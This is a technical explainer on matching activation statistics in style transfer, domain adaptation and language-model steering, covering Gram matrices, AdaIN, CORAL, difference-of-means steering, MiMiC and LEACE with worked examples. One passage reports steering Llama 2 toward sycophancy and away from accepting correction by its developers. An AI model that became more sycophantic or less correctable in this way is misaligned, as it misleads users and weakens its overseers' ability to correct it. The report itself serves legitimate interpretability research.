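# What matching feature statistics in style transfer and domain adaptation teaches about steering language models

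## What do style transfer, domain adaptation and steering change inside a network?

Style transfer, domain adaptation and activation steering all work on the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Style transfer redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. Domain adaptation helps a network that learned from one kind of image, such as photographs, to recognise things in another kind, such as drawings. Steering changes the tone or behaviour of a language model while it generates text, such as by making it more cheerful or less inclined to flatter. Most of the basic methods of style transfer and domain adaptation came out of computer vision between 2014 and 2017, while steering took its present form in 2023. In all three, researchers summarise many internal values as a few statistics, mostly averages and correlations, and use those to decide what to change.

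### Layers, activations and channels

A neural network does a series of simple calculations in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, combines them using a set of weights, and passes on the result. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers a layer computes are its activations, and they vary with the input.

In a convolutional network, the usual design for images until a few years ago, most layers are banks of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and gives a high value wherever the patch underneath fits its pattern, such as a diagonal edge or a spot of orange. The values of one filter across all positions form a channel (called a "feature map" in older papers). Pooling layers shrink these maps, so filters deeper in the network respond to larger and more complicated parts of the picture. Most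 early style transfer work used VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used its 16 convolutional and 5 pooling layers. The first convolutional layer has 64 channels and the deepest ones have 512.

The activations of one layer can be written as a table, with a row for each channel and a column for each position in the image. Nearly all the methods discussed here do arithmetic on such tables.

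A language model produces the same kind of table, with tokens in place of positions. A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that depends only on which token it is. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back in, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the updates from all earlier layers. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's, and feed-forward layers work on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in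 large ones.

Because the layers only add to the residual stream, a researcher can steer the model by adding a vector of their own, which all later layers take as part of their input.

The two tables differ in how likely a single coordinate is to have its own meaning. A channel in VGG-19 often has one because it is the output of a particular filter. There is less reason to expect this in the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating all its coordinates, along with the weights that interact with them, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

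Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which keep activations in a manageable range. A normalisation layer takes a group of activations, subtracts their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The values 2, 4 and 6 have mean 4 and standard deviation 1.63, so they become −1.22, 0 and 1.22 before the scale and shift. The variants differ mainly in which activations they group together, as *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) explains. Batch normalisation pools one channel over all positions of all the images in a training batch. Instance normalisation pools one channel over the positions of a single image. Layer normalisation, introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016), pools across the channels of one example, which in a transformer are the coordinates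 of one token's vector. Transformers usually apply it to the input of each layer, so the next layer rescales anything added to the residual stream.

### The Gatys method

Gatys and colleagues began with textures such as pebbles or bark. Two photographs of the same gravel show different stones in different places, so a description of the texture has to leave position out. Their answer was the Gram matrix. For each pair of channels in a layer, multiply the two activations at every position and add up the products:

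$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$. Take a layer with two channels and three positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Channel B | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Channel A with itself gives 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Channel B with itself gives 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. A with B gives 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. The Gram matrix is therefore

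$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 5 \\ 5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Shuffling the three columns doesn't change these numbers, but rearranging channel B alone, to 1, 0, 2, raises the entry for A with B from 5 to 7. So the matrix shows which features occur together and how strongly, but not where.

The calculation does not subtract the means, which are 2 for channel A and 1 for channel B. Subtracting them first turns the rows into −1, 0, 1 and 1, −1, 0, whose products add up to −1. The two channels therefore vary slightly in opposite directions, even though their Gram entry is +5. Dividing that entry by the number of positions gives 5/3, which is the covariance, −1/3, plus the product of the means, 2. A Gram matrix thus mixes the first and second moments. *Multispectral Texture Synthesis using RGB Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the centred version also works well for synthesising textures.

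To get from textures to style transfer, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, combined the Gram matrices of a painting with the ordinary activations of a photograph:

1. Run the painting through VGG-19 and store its Gram matrices at five layers, from the shallowest block of the network to the deepest.
2. Run the photograph through and store its full table of activations at one deep layer.
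3. Run an image of random noise through the same network. The content loss is half the sum of squared differences between its activations and the photograph's at the deep layer, position by position. The style loss is the squared difference between its Gram matrices and the painting's, scaled for the size of each layer, with a weight of one fifth on each of the five.
4. Multiply the content loss by a weight α and the style loss by a weight β, and add them. Work out how the total would change with each pixel, adjust the pixels to lower it, and repeat until both losses are low.

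The method keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the picture until the activations it causes have the photograph's layout and the painting's statistics. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, this could take up to an hour on a graphics card of the time.

Usually no image satisfies both demands perfectly, so the ratio of α to β matters. A ratio of 1 to 10,000 produced a texture made from the painting with hardly any of the photograph left, while 1 to 10 kept the photograph clear but made the style weak. Gatys and colleagues acknowledged that nobody has a precise definition of style. They gave the example of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, whose style cannot appear in a picture without shapes that look like its stars.

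The full set of Gram matrices in the texture work came to about 852,000 values. Gatys and colleagues cut this to about 177,000 with hardly any loss in quality, and found that 1,024 values, the average of each channel in five layers, already produced interesting textures. This is relevant to steering, which normally uses only an average per channel. The averages have to come from trained features, since texture synthesis failed when the same network had random weights.

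Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, offer an intuition for why an average can carry style. Imagine a channel that responds to a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes gives that channel a high average. Raise the photograph's channel to the same average, keep its spatial pattern, and a decoder network that turns activations back into pixels will paint the strokes in. Their method, AdaIN, does this for every channel at once:

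$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

Here $x$ is a channel of the photograph and $y$ is the same channel of the painting. The formula is the same as for normalisation, except that the painting's statistics replace the learned scale and shift. AdaIN needs one pass through the network instead of a long search over pixels, so it is nearly a thousand times faster than the Gatys method.

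### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation means training a model on labelled data from a source domain so that it also works on unlabelled data from a target domain. For example, the source domain might be labelled photographs of dogs, chairs and bicycles, and the target domain might be unlabelled drawings that someone wants to sort into the same categories.

A network trained on photographs has trouble with drawings because they produce different activations. Drawings have little colour, a lot of blank paper and hard outlines, so some channels stay near zero and others run high. The activations for a drawn dog therefore fall outside the region that the final layers learned to associate with photographed dogs. Most methods in this line of work try to bring the two distributions of activations together, in the hope that the boundaries learned on photographs will also hold for drawings.

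Batch normalisation is the simplest case. After training, a batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean stored from the training photographs. If a channel averages 5 on photographs and 2 on drawings, the layer centres photographs at 0 but drawings at −3 (before dividing by the standard deviation). Recomputing the mean and variance on the drawings removes this gap without labels or retraining. In 2016, Sun and colleagues also matched covariances, by removing the correlations of the source data and imposing those of the target.

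*Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proved that matching Gram matrices, as the Gatys method does, amounts to minimising a distance already familiar in domain adaptation. A sample in domain adaptation is normally a whole image, but in style transfer it is one position within an image, so a layer of 14 by 14 positions gives 196 samples from a single painting.

### The steering recipe

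Steering a language model with a difference of means takes even less machinery:

1. Collect two sets of texts, one with the property you want and one without it, for instance positive and negative restaurant reviews.
2. Run all of them through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average each set, which gives two vectors, and subtract the second from the first.
4. Multiply the difference by a number, the steering strength.
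5. While the model generates new text, add the result to the residual stream at the same layer.

In symbols, $h' = h + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $h$ is a token's activation vector, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two averages. This method requires no training or search. Like AdaIN, and unlike the Gatys method, it changes the activations directly and leaves the input unchanged. Someone must sort the texts first, whereas domain adaptation has to work without labels on the target side.

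In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (2024), Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues averaged the activations of texts in one style, subtracted the average of the other styles, and added the difference at layers 18 to 20 of Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. This clearly shifted the sentiment of responses to prompts that invite an opinion, but had no notable effect on responses to factual prompts, such as who painted the *Mona Lisa*. Recording the activations took at most 8 hours per dataset, compared with 100 to 150 hours for an older approach that trained a separate vector for each sentence.

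The two sets can each contain a single prompt. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used "Love" and "Hate" in their best-known example. They also steered GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, by adding a vector equal to the activations for "weddings" minus those for a blank space. At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

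The difference between a single pair of prompts also reflects whatever else distinguishes them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair is a multiple-choice question that appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer showing the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. The activations come from the position of that letter. Pairing puts the same questions on both sides, so much of their subject matter cancels. It does not alter the arithmetic, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the two averages. The method then adds the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt.

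With the sycophancy vector at strength 2, Llama 2 agreed that eating only dessert was a great idea, and at −2 it recommended a balanced diet. The multiple-choice results for the 13-billion-parameter chat model were less consistent. Its average probability of choosing the "corrigible" answer, which accepts correction by its developers, rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at strength 1 and fell to 0.45 at −1. Adding the sycophancy vector with a positive sign should have raised the sycophancy score, but it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60.

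AdaIN removes the photograph's own mean before adding the painting's, so the result always has the painting's mean. Steering instead adds a fixed amount to the activations, whatever their starting values. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) observes that this ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same steering strength can have different results in different contexts.

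### A short chronology

The idea of describing a texture by statistics is older than deep learning. In *Neural Style Transfer*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2017) trace it from Julesz, who used statistics of raw pixels, to Portilla and Simoncelli, who used the responses of hand-designed filters.

| Year | Field | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Textures | Portilla and Simoncelli match statistics of filter responses |
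| 2013 | Forerunner of steering | Arithmetic on word vectors solves simple analogies |
| 2014–2016 | Domain adaptation | Several groups train networks to shrink the distance between source and target activations |
| 2015 | Style transfer | Gatys and colleagues introduce Gram matrices of network features in May and style transfer in August |
| 2016 | Domain adaptation | Sun and colleagues match covariances |
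| 2016 | Forerunner of steering | Researchers shift image generators along a "smile" direction |
| 2017 | Style transfer | Huang and Belongie transfer arbitrary styles in one pass |
| 2022 | Steering | Subramani and colleagues find steering vectors for single sentences by gradient descent |
| 2023 | Steering | Turner and colleagues subtract the activations of two prompts, and Panickssery and colleagues average over many pairs |

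The early methods are still in use. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) synthesises textures with the 2015 procedure but weights the layers differently, and *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies contrastive activation addition to models of up to 70 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues' account of the origins of steering includes the word vectors and the smile direction but not the Gatys method.

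## Is adding a steering vector the same mathematics as transferring a style?

The mathematics is the same for the simplest methods. Adding a difference-of-means steering vector shifts one set of activations so that its mean matches that of another. This is the simplest of a family of maps that style transfer and domain adaptation also use. Other maps in the family match spreads and correlations as well, and researchers in vision and in language modelling arrived at the same formula for these five years apart. The fields differ more in what they average over than in the maps themselves, though some recent steering methods instead match the covariance between the activations and a label.

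### Gram matrices as a distance between distributions

The proof by Li and colleagues that connects style transfer to domain adaptation rests on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are. Pick a list of features $\phi(x)$ to compute for every sample, average the features over each set, and take the squared distance between the two averages:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\phi(x_k) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l}\phi(y_l)\Big\|^2$$

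Multiplying out the square leaves only products of the form $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$. A function $k(x,y)$ that gives this product directly is called a kernel. With a kernel, nobody has to write out the features:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,k'}k(x_k,x_{k'}) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{l,l'}k(y_l,y_{l'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{k,l}k(x_k,y_l)$$

For style transfer, let each sample be the activation vector at one position of an image, and let the features be all the products of two channels, $x_ix_j$. The average of these products over $M$ positions is the Gram matrix divided by $M$. If both images have $M$ positions, $\text{MMD}^2$ is therefore the sum of squared differences between the two Gram matrices, divided by $M^2$. The kernel for these features is

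$$\sum_{i,j} x_ix_j\,y_iy_j = (x\cdot y)^2,$$

which is a second-order polynomial kernel. The Gatys style loss for a layer with $N$ channels comes out as exactly $\text{MMD}^2/4N^2$.

Both routes give 8 for the two-channel example from the last section. The original Gram matrix has the entries 14, 5, 5 and 5, and rearranging channel B raises the two off-diagonal entries to 7, so the squared differences between the matrices' entries add up to 2² + 2² = 8. The kernel route uses the squared dot product of every pair of positions. These squares add up to 271 when both positions come from the original table, 319 when both come from the rearranged one, and 291 when one comes from each, which gives 271 + 319 − 2 × 291 = 8.

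Other kernels compare other statistics:

| Kernel | What must be equal for the distance to be zero |
|---|---|
| $x\cdot y$ | Means |
| $(x\cdot y)^2$ | Gram matrices (per position) |
| $(x\cdot y + c)^2$, with $c>0$ | Means and Gram matrices, and so covariances |
| Gaussian | The whole distribution |

The first row matters most for steering. With the linear kernel, $\text{MMD}^2$ is the squared length of the difference between the two means, and that difference is the steering vector. Li and colleagues used this kernel as a style loss and got pictures comparable to those from Gram matrices, though the textures from the deeper layers had thicker strokes.

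The Gram distance in the second row is zero between a set of activations and its mirror image, because flipping the sign of every activation leaves all the products $x_ix_j$ unchanged. This doesn't matter in VGG-19, since the layers used in these experiments output no negative values, but it would in a language model. The residual stream has values of both signs, so a Gram loss there could not distinguish a shift along a steering vector from an equal shift in the opposite direction when both start from zero.

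### From a distance to a map

A distance measures whether two sets match, but not how to move one onto the other. The Gatys method gets around this by searching over pixels. AdaIN and steering need a rule that turns each activation vector into a new one, and most of the rules have the form

$$T(x) = A(x-\mu_0)+\mu_1$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the source (the photograph, or texts without the behaviour) and $\mu_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ are those of the target. Maps like this, which multiply by a matrix and add a vector, are called affine. Whatever the matrix $A$, the result has mean $\mu_1$. Its covariance is $A\Sigma_0A^\top$, so the choice of $A$ decides what else matches.

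If $A$ is the identity matrix, the map is $T(x) = x + (\mu_1-\mu_0)$, which is steering with strength 1. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) rewrites a range of steering methods in a common notation and finds that contrastive activation addition and several others are shifts of this kind. These methods differ in how they obtain the vector. The most similar methods in vision are the linear-kernel loss and the recentring of a batch normalisation layer on a new domain.

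To apply a map partway, both fields mix its output with the original activation, giving $(1-\lambda)x+\lambda T(x)$. For a shift this reduces to $x+\lambda(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, so $\lambda$ is the ordinary steering strength. *Wasserstein Style Transfer* (Mroueh, 2019) justifies this mixing when both distributions are Gaussian and $T$ is the optimal transport map. The distribution of the mixed activations then minimises $(1-\lambda)$ times the squared Wasserstein distance from the source plus $\lambda$ times the squared Wasserstein distance from the target. In that case $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between source and target, as the content and style weights do in the Gatys method.

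### Matching each channel separately

AdaIN scales each channel by a separate factor as well as shifting it. Its matrix $A$ is diagonal, and each diagonal entry is the ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$ for one channel.

The steering counterpart is Linear-AcT, which Rodríguez and colleagues introduced. For each channel, it reduces a sentence to one value by averaging over the tokens. It then sorts the source values and the target values, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on up to the largest, and fits a straight line $\omega a+\beta$ through the pairs. Least squares gives

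$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}\tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b-\omega m_a$$

where $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ are the sorted source and target values, $m_a$ and $m_b$ are their means, and a tilde means that the mean has come off. (The formula printed in the paper has the target values in the denominator. This must be a slip, because it would halve a channel that should double.)

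This slope equals $r\,\sigma_1/\sigma_0$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two sorted lists. If the two distributions have the same shape, $r$ is 1 and Linear-AcT is the same as AdaIN. Otherwise $r$ is below 1 and Linear-AcT scales activations by a slightly smaller factor than AdaIN does.

A straight-line map can't change the shape of a distribution. *In the light of feature distributions* (2021) notes that after AdaIN matches the mean and variance, differences in the higher moments remain. Matching the sorted values directly removes these differences, at least within each channel. Image processing has long used this method, called histogram matching. The map is $T(x)=Q_1(F_0(x))$, where $F_0(x)$ is the share of source values at or below $x$, and $Q_1$ returns the target value at that share. For example, it sends the source's 90th percentile to the target's 90th percentile. Rodríguez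 and colleagues start from this map, which moves values the least on average in one dimension, but use a straight line instead because a language model has too many activations to store a curve for each.

Suppose a channel has the source values 1, 2, 3 and the target values 0, 0, 3, as it might if a feature is usually off in the target:

| Map | 1 becomes | 2 becomes | 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
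| Mean shift | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AdaIN | −0.73 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Linear-AcT | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Sorted values | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All four results have the target's mean of 1, and AdaIN also matches its standard deviation. But AdaIN and Linear-AcT both produce a negative value, and the target has no negative values.

### Matching correlations

All the maps so far transform each channel separately. Li, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Style Transfer via Feature Transforms*, tried histogram matching on each channel and found that it transferred a painting's overall colour but broke its patterns into pieces. They attributed this to ignoring the correlations between channels, and proposed whitening and colouring instead.

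The method needs the square root of a matrix. A covariance matrix factors into $\Sigma = EDE^\top$, where the columns of $E$ are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the variance along each of them. Its square root is $\Sigma^{1/2}=ED^{1/2}E^\top$, and $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is the inverse of that. The steps are then:

1. Subtract the photograph's mean.
2. Multiply by $\Sigma_0^{-1/2}$. The channels now have variance 1 and no correlation with each other (whitening).
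3. Multiply by $\Sigma_1^{1/2}$ to give them the painting's variances and correlations (colouring).
4. Add the painting's mean.

So $A=\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_0^{-1/2}$. When Li, Fang and colleagues stopped after step 2 and turned the whitened activations back into a picture, it kept its layout but lost the brushstrokes of *Starry Night*.

CORAL (correlation alignment) does the same two multiplications for domain adaptation. In *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016) give the example of Western films, in which most people wear hats, so a feature for heads correlates with a feature for hats. A classifier trained only on other films won't have learned this. CORAL transforms the labelled source features to have the target's correlations, then trains the classifier on them. Unlike style transfer, it first scales every feature to mean 0 and variance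 1. It also adds the identity matrix to both covariances to keep the inverse stable, so the final match is only approximate.

AdaIN and full whitening are the two ends of a range. *AdaWCT* (Dufour, Poirier-Ginter and colleagues, 2022) splits the channels into groups and whitens and colours within each group. Groups of one channel give AdaIN, and a single group of all channels gives the full method. The grouping is meant to save parameters. In the paper's image generator, a network produces the colouring matrix from a style vector of 512 numbers, and a full matrix for 256 channels takes about 33 million weights each place the method is applied.

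### Many maps give the same covariance

Whitening and colouring is not the only way to match a covariance. Between the two steps, one can insert any orthogonal matrix $Q$, meaning a rotation or reflection:

$$A=\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,Q\,\Sigma_0^{-1/2}$$

Whitened activations have the same variance in every direction, so rotating them moves the individual activations without changing their covariance. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *A Closed-form Solution to Universal Style Transfer*, inserted random rotations and got very different pictures, all with the same matched statistics.

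Two channels are enough to see the problem. Let both means be zero, let the source covariance be the identity, and let the target covariance be

$$\Sigma_1=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},$$

so the target channels have a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8. A map $A$ matches if $AA^\top=\Sigma_1$. These two do:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}2.24&0\\1.79&1.34\end{pmatrix}$$

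$S$ is the symmetric square root of $\Sigma_1$. $L$ is its Cholesky factor, which has a zero in the upper corner and which numerical software often computes because it takes few operations. $-S$ also matches, since the two minus signs cancel. Each map $A$ moves the points by a mean squared distance of $\text{tr}\,\Sigma_0+\text{tr}\,\Sigma_1-2\,\text{tr}\,A = 12-2\,\text{tr}\,A$, where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

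| Map | Correlation afterwards | Mean squared movement | Where the point (1, −1) goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 0.8 | 4 | (1, −1) |
| $-S$ | 0.8 | 20 | (−1, 1) |
| $L$ | 0.8 | 4.85 | (2.24, 0.45) |
| AdaIN | 0 | 3.06 | (2.24, −2.24) |

The first three maps produce the same mean and covariance, and the same distribution if the source is Gaussian. Yet an activation that is high on the first channel and low on the second stays where it is under $S$ and becomes its opposite under $-S$. *Neural Artistic Style and Color Transfer Using Deep Learning* (2025) warns that an affine map can likewise give a photograph the right proportions of each colour while turning black pixels white and white pixels black.

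AdaIN moves the points less than $S$ does, but only because it matches less. Its failure to match the correlation also depends on the choice of axes. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the target channels become uncorrelated, with variances 9 and 1, and AdaIN stretches the first by 3 and leaves the second alone, which is the same map as $S$. A method that works channel by channel can therefore match everything or miss all the correlation in the same data, depending on which directions count as channels. This is a bigger problem in the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary, than in VGG-19. A mean shift does not depend on the choice of axes.

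### Choosing the map that moves activations least

The usual way to pick one map is to require the smallest average squared movement. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) works out the resulting map for steering. It considers affine maps that change the activations of texts in the source class, such as toxic texts, and leave those of the target class unchanged.

Their first proposition is that the smallest change that makes the two class means equal is to add $\mu_1-\mu_0$ to every source activation. If a map $T$ moves each source activation $x$ by $d(x)=T(x)-x$, the means match only when the average of $d$ is $\mu_1-\mu_0$. The mean squared length of $d$ equals the squared length of this average plus the variance of $d$, so it is smallest when the variance is zero and every point moves by the same vector. This argument holds even if $T$ is not affine.

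Belrose and colleagues showed that when classes have equal mean activations, no linear classifier can tell them apart better than one that ignores the activations. Singh and colleagues build on this result. A nonlinear classifier may still succeed, because a shift doesn't change the covariance, which can differ between classes.

Their second proposition adds the requirement that the covariances match too. The least change is then

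$$A=\Sigma_0^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\Sigma_1\Sigma_0^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_0^{-1/2}$$

which Singh and colleagues call MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals". It is also the optimal transport map between two Gaussian distributions with these means and covariances. Substituting it into $A\Sigma_0A^\top$ gives $\Sigma_1$, so it does match. To see why it moves the points least, write out the mean squared movement of any affine map that matches both statistics:

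$$\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|^2+\text{tr}\,\Sigma_0+\text{tr}\,\Sigma_1-2\,\text{tr}(A\Sigma_0)$$

Only the last term depends on $A$, so the best map maximizes $\text{tr}(A\Sigma_0)$. Substituting the general form with $Q$ turns this into the trace of $Q$ times the fixed matrix $\Sigma_0^{1/2}\Sigma_1^{1/2}$. The trace is largest when $Q$ undoes the rotation in that matrix, and the resulting $A$ is MiMiC.

Lu and colleagues derived this formula for style transfer in 2019 using a trace argument, and called the method optimal style transfer. Mroueh published the same map that year. Singh and colleagues cite neither paper. Their proof wrongly assumes that the matching condition is convex, meaning that the average of two solutions is also a solution. $S$ and $-S$ both satisfy the condition, but their average is zero, which does not. The proposition still holds because the trace argument doesn't use this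 assumption.

In the two-channel example, the formula and whitening and colouring both give $S$. Mroueh shows that the two methods agree whenever the covariances commute, meaning that $\Sigma_0\Sigma_1=\Sigma_1\Sigma_0$, and that both reduce to AdaIN when the covariances are diagonal. When the covariances don't commute, whitening and colouring moves the points further than necessary. For example, if the source variances are 4 and 1 instead of 1 and 1, the mean squared distance moved is 3 for whitening and colouring and 2.83 for MiMiC. *GIST* (2024) still uses the map for photorealistic style transfer.

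| What the map matches | Vision | Language models | Are the formulas the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Recentring on a new domain | Difference of means | Yes, at strength 1 |
| Mean and scale of each channel | AdaIN | Linear-AcT | If the source and target distributions have the same shape |
| Sorted values of each channel | Histogram matching | Quantile transport | Yes |
| Mean and covariance | Whitening and colouring, CORAL | MiMiC | If the covariances commute (and without CORAL's added identity) |
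| Mean and covariance, with least movement | Optimal style transfer | MiMiC | Yes |

Requiring activations to move as little as possible is an extra assumption, made to preserve content. The two sets of activations don't determine which source point should map to which target point. Lu and colleagues take the requirement from the content loss in the Gatys method, which penalises a picture when its activations move away from the photograph's. The requirement preserves content to the extent that nearby activations have similar content.

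The assumption that plain distance in activation space is the right measure of damage matters more for matching the covariance than for matching the mean. Suppose that movement in one direction counts ten times as much as in another, because it damages content more. The best shift is still the difference of means, by the same argument, but the best map for matching the covariance usually changes. Using MiMiC therefore depends on the assumption, while adding a steering vector at strength 1 does not, as long as the goal is only to make the means equal.

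Unlike AdaIN, which corrects for each photograph's own statistics, a steering method uses a source mean measured beforehand on a collection of texts. The match therefore holds on average over similar texts but may not hold for a single reply. MiMiC also needs a rule for identifying which activations belong to the source class. When Singh and colleagues used it to reduce toxic text, they changed an activation only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one.

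### Constraining the covariance with a label

Sorting activations into classes while a model is generating text is inconvenient, and some methods avoid it by using one map for everything. They still need labels to construct the map. Let $Z$ be 1 for texts with a concept and 0 for texts without it, and let $p$ be the share of texts with it. The covariance between the activations and the label is

$$\text{Cov}(X,Z)=p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

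which is the steering vector times a constant. Making this covariance zero is thus the same as making the class means equal. Adding a vector can't do it any more, though, since moving every text by the same amount leaves the gap between the classes as wide as before.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues developed, is the affine map that closes the gap with the least mean squared movement. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, state it as

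$$A=I-W^+(W\Sigma_{XZ})(W\Sigma_{XZ})^+W, \qquad T(x)=\mu+A(x-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance with the label, $\mu$ is the mean of all the texts together, and $W$ is the whitening matrix for all of them together. The sign $^+$ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which is the ordinary inverse when there is one. For a single yes-or-no concept and an invertible covariance $\Sigma$, this simplifies to

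$$T(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta, \qquad \delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$$

In this form LEACE looks a lot like steering, because it moves every activation along the difference of means. But the fraction in front sets a separate strength for each activation. This fraction is a linear score for the concept, with weights in the same direction as those of linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier. Activations that score high move back along $\delta$ and those that score low move forward, which brings both class means to the overall mean.

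For example, take two equally common classes with means (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and let the covariance of all the texts together be 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. The simplest way to erase the concept is to set the first coordinate to zero, which moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE instead sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2/2,\;x_2)$. This keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second one predicts, and reduces the mean squared distance to 1.5.

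Gaintseva and colleagues prove that a common form of steering, which projects the steering direction out of the activation, is a special case of LEACE. This form replaces the activation $h$ with $h-(h\cdot s)s$, where $s$ is the steering direction with length 1. The proof assumes that activations have mean zero and identity covariance, and it doesn't cover adding a fixed vector.

Often the goal is to replace one concept with another rather than erase it, as when someone wants a model to be helpful instead of toxic. Doubling the change LEACE makes to each representation reverses the sign of the covariance with the label, which Gaintseva and colleagues call LEACE-Switch. But this swaps the two concepts, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses.

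MidSteer uses a separate label for each concept. With $Z_1$ marking horses and $Z_2$ marking motorcycles, it requires that $\text{Cov}(T(X),Z_1)=\text{Cov}(X,Z_2)$. After the change, the activations must covary with "horse" the way they used to covary with "motorcycle". The map with the least movement has

$$A=I+W^+\big(W\Sigma_{XZ_2}-W\Sigma_{XZ_1}\big)\big(W\Sigma_{XZ_1}\big)^+W$$

and, as before, $T(x)=\mu+A(x-\mu)$. If no text has the second concept, $\Sigma_{XZ_2}$ is zero and the formula turns back into LEACE. For one pair of concepts, each activation moves along the difference between the two label covariances, by an amount that depends on its score for "horse". In an image generator, this left prompts for motorcycles almost untouched, while LEACE-Switch turned many of the results into horses.

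MidSteer is closer to an ordinary steering vector than its formula suggests. The covariance with "horse" equals the share of horses in the data, $p_1$, times the distance of the horse mean from the overall mean, and the same goes for motorcycles. The constraint therefore sends the horse mean to

$$\mu+\frac{p_2}{p_1}(\mu_{\text{motorcycle}}-\mu)$$

If the two concepts are equally common, MidSteer moves the horse mean to the motorcycle mean, as a difference-of-means vector would. If motorcycles are half as common as horses, the horse mean lands only halfway between the overall mean and the motorcycle mean. How far MidSteer moves the activations therefore depends on how common each concept is in the texts used for the estimate, whereas a difference of means depends only on the texts within each class.

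## Does matching more than the mean work better?

Matching more than the mean usually works better for images, by modest margins. For language models, it depends on the task. Matching covariances reduced gender bias in one classification task far more than matching means did. In generated text, much of the apparent gain comes from steering more strongly, which a plain steering vector can also do. In the most detailed test so far of a map that matches more than the mean, from October 2026, the map's default settings gave the same results as a difference of means.

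### Why Gram matrices are unstable

The Gram matrix contains far more numbers than a list of channel means, but it doesn't determine the means. For a single channel, the Gram entry divided by the number of positions is the variance plus the squared mean, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. In *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017) traced a common fault of the Gatys method to this ambiguity.

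A channel with the value 0.707 everywhere has no spread and a mean square of 0.5. A channel that is 0 at half the positions and 1 at the other half has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and its mean square is also 0.5. If these were brightness values, the first would be a flat grey and the second a mix of black and white. During the search over pixels, the mean can therefore fall while the spread grows, with no change in the style loss. In the finished texture, brightness and contrast vary from one area to the next, and the effect gets worse as the output gets larger.

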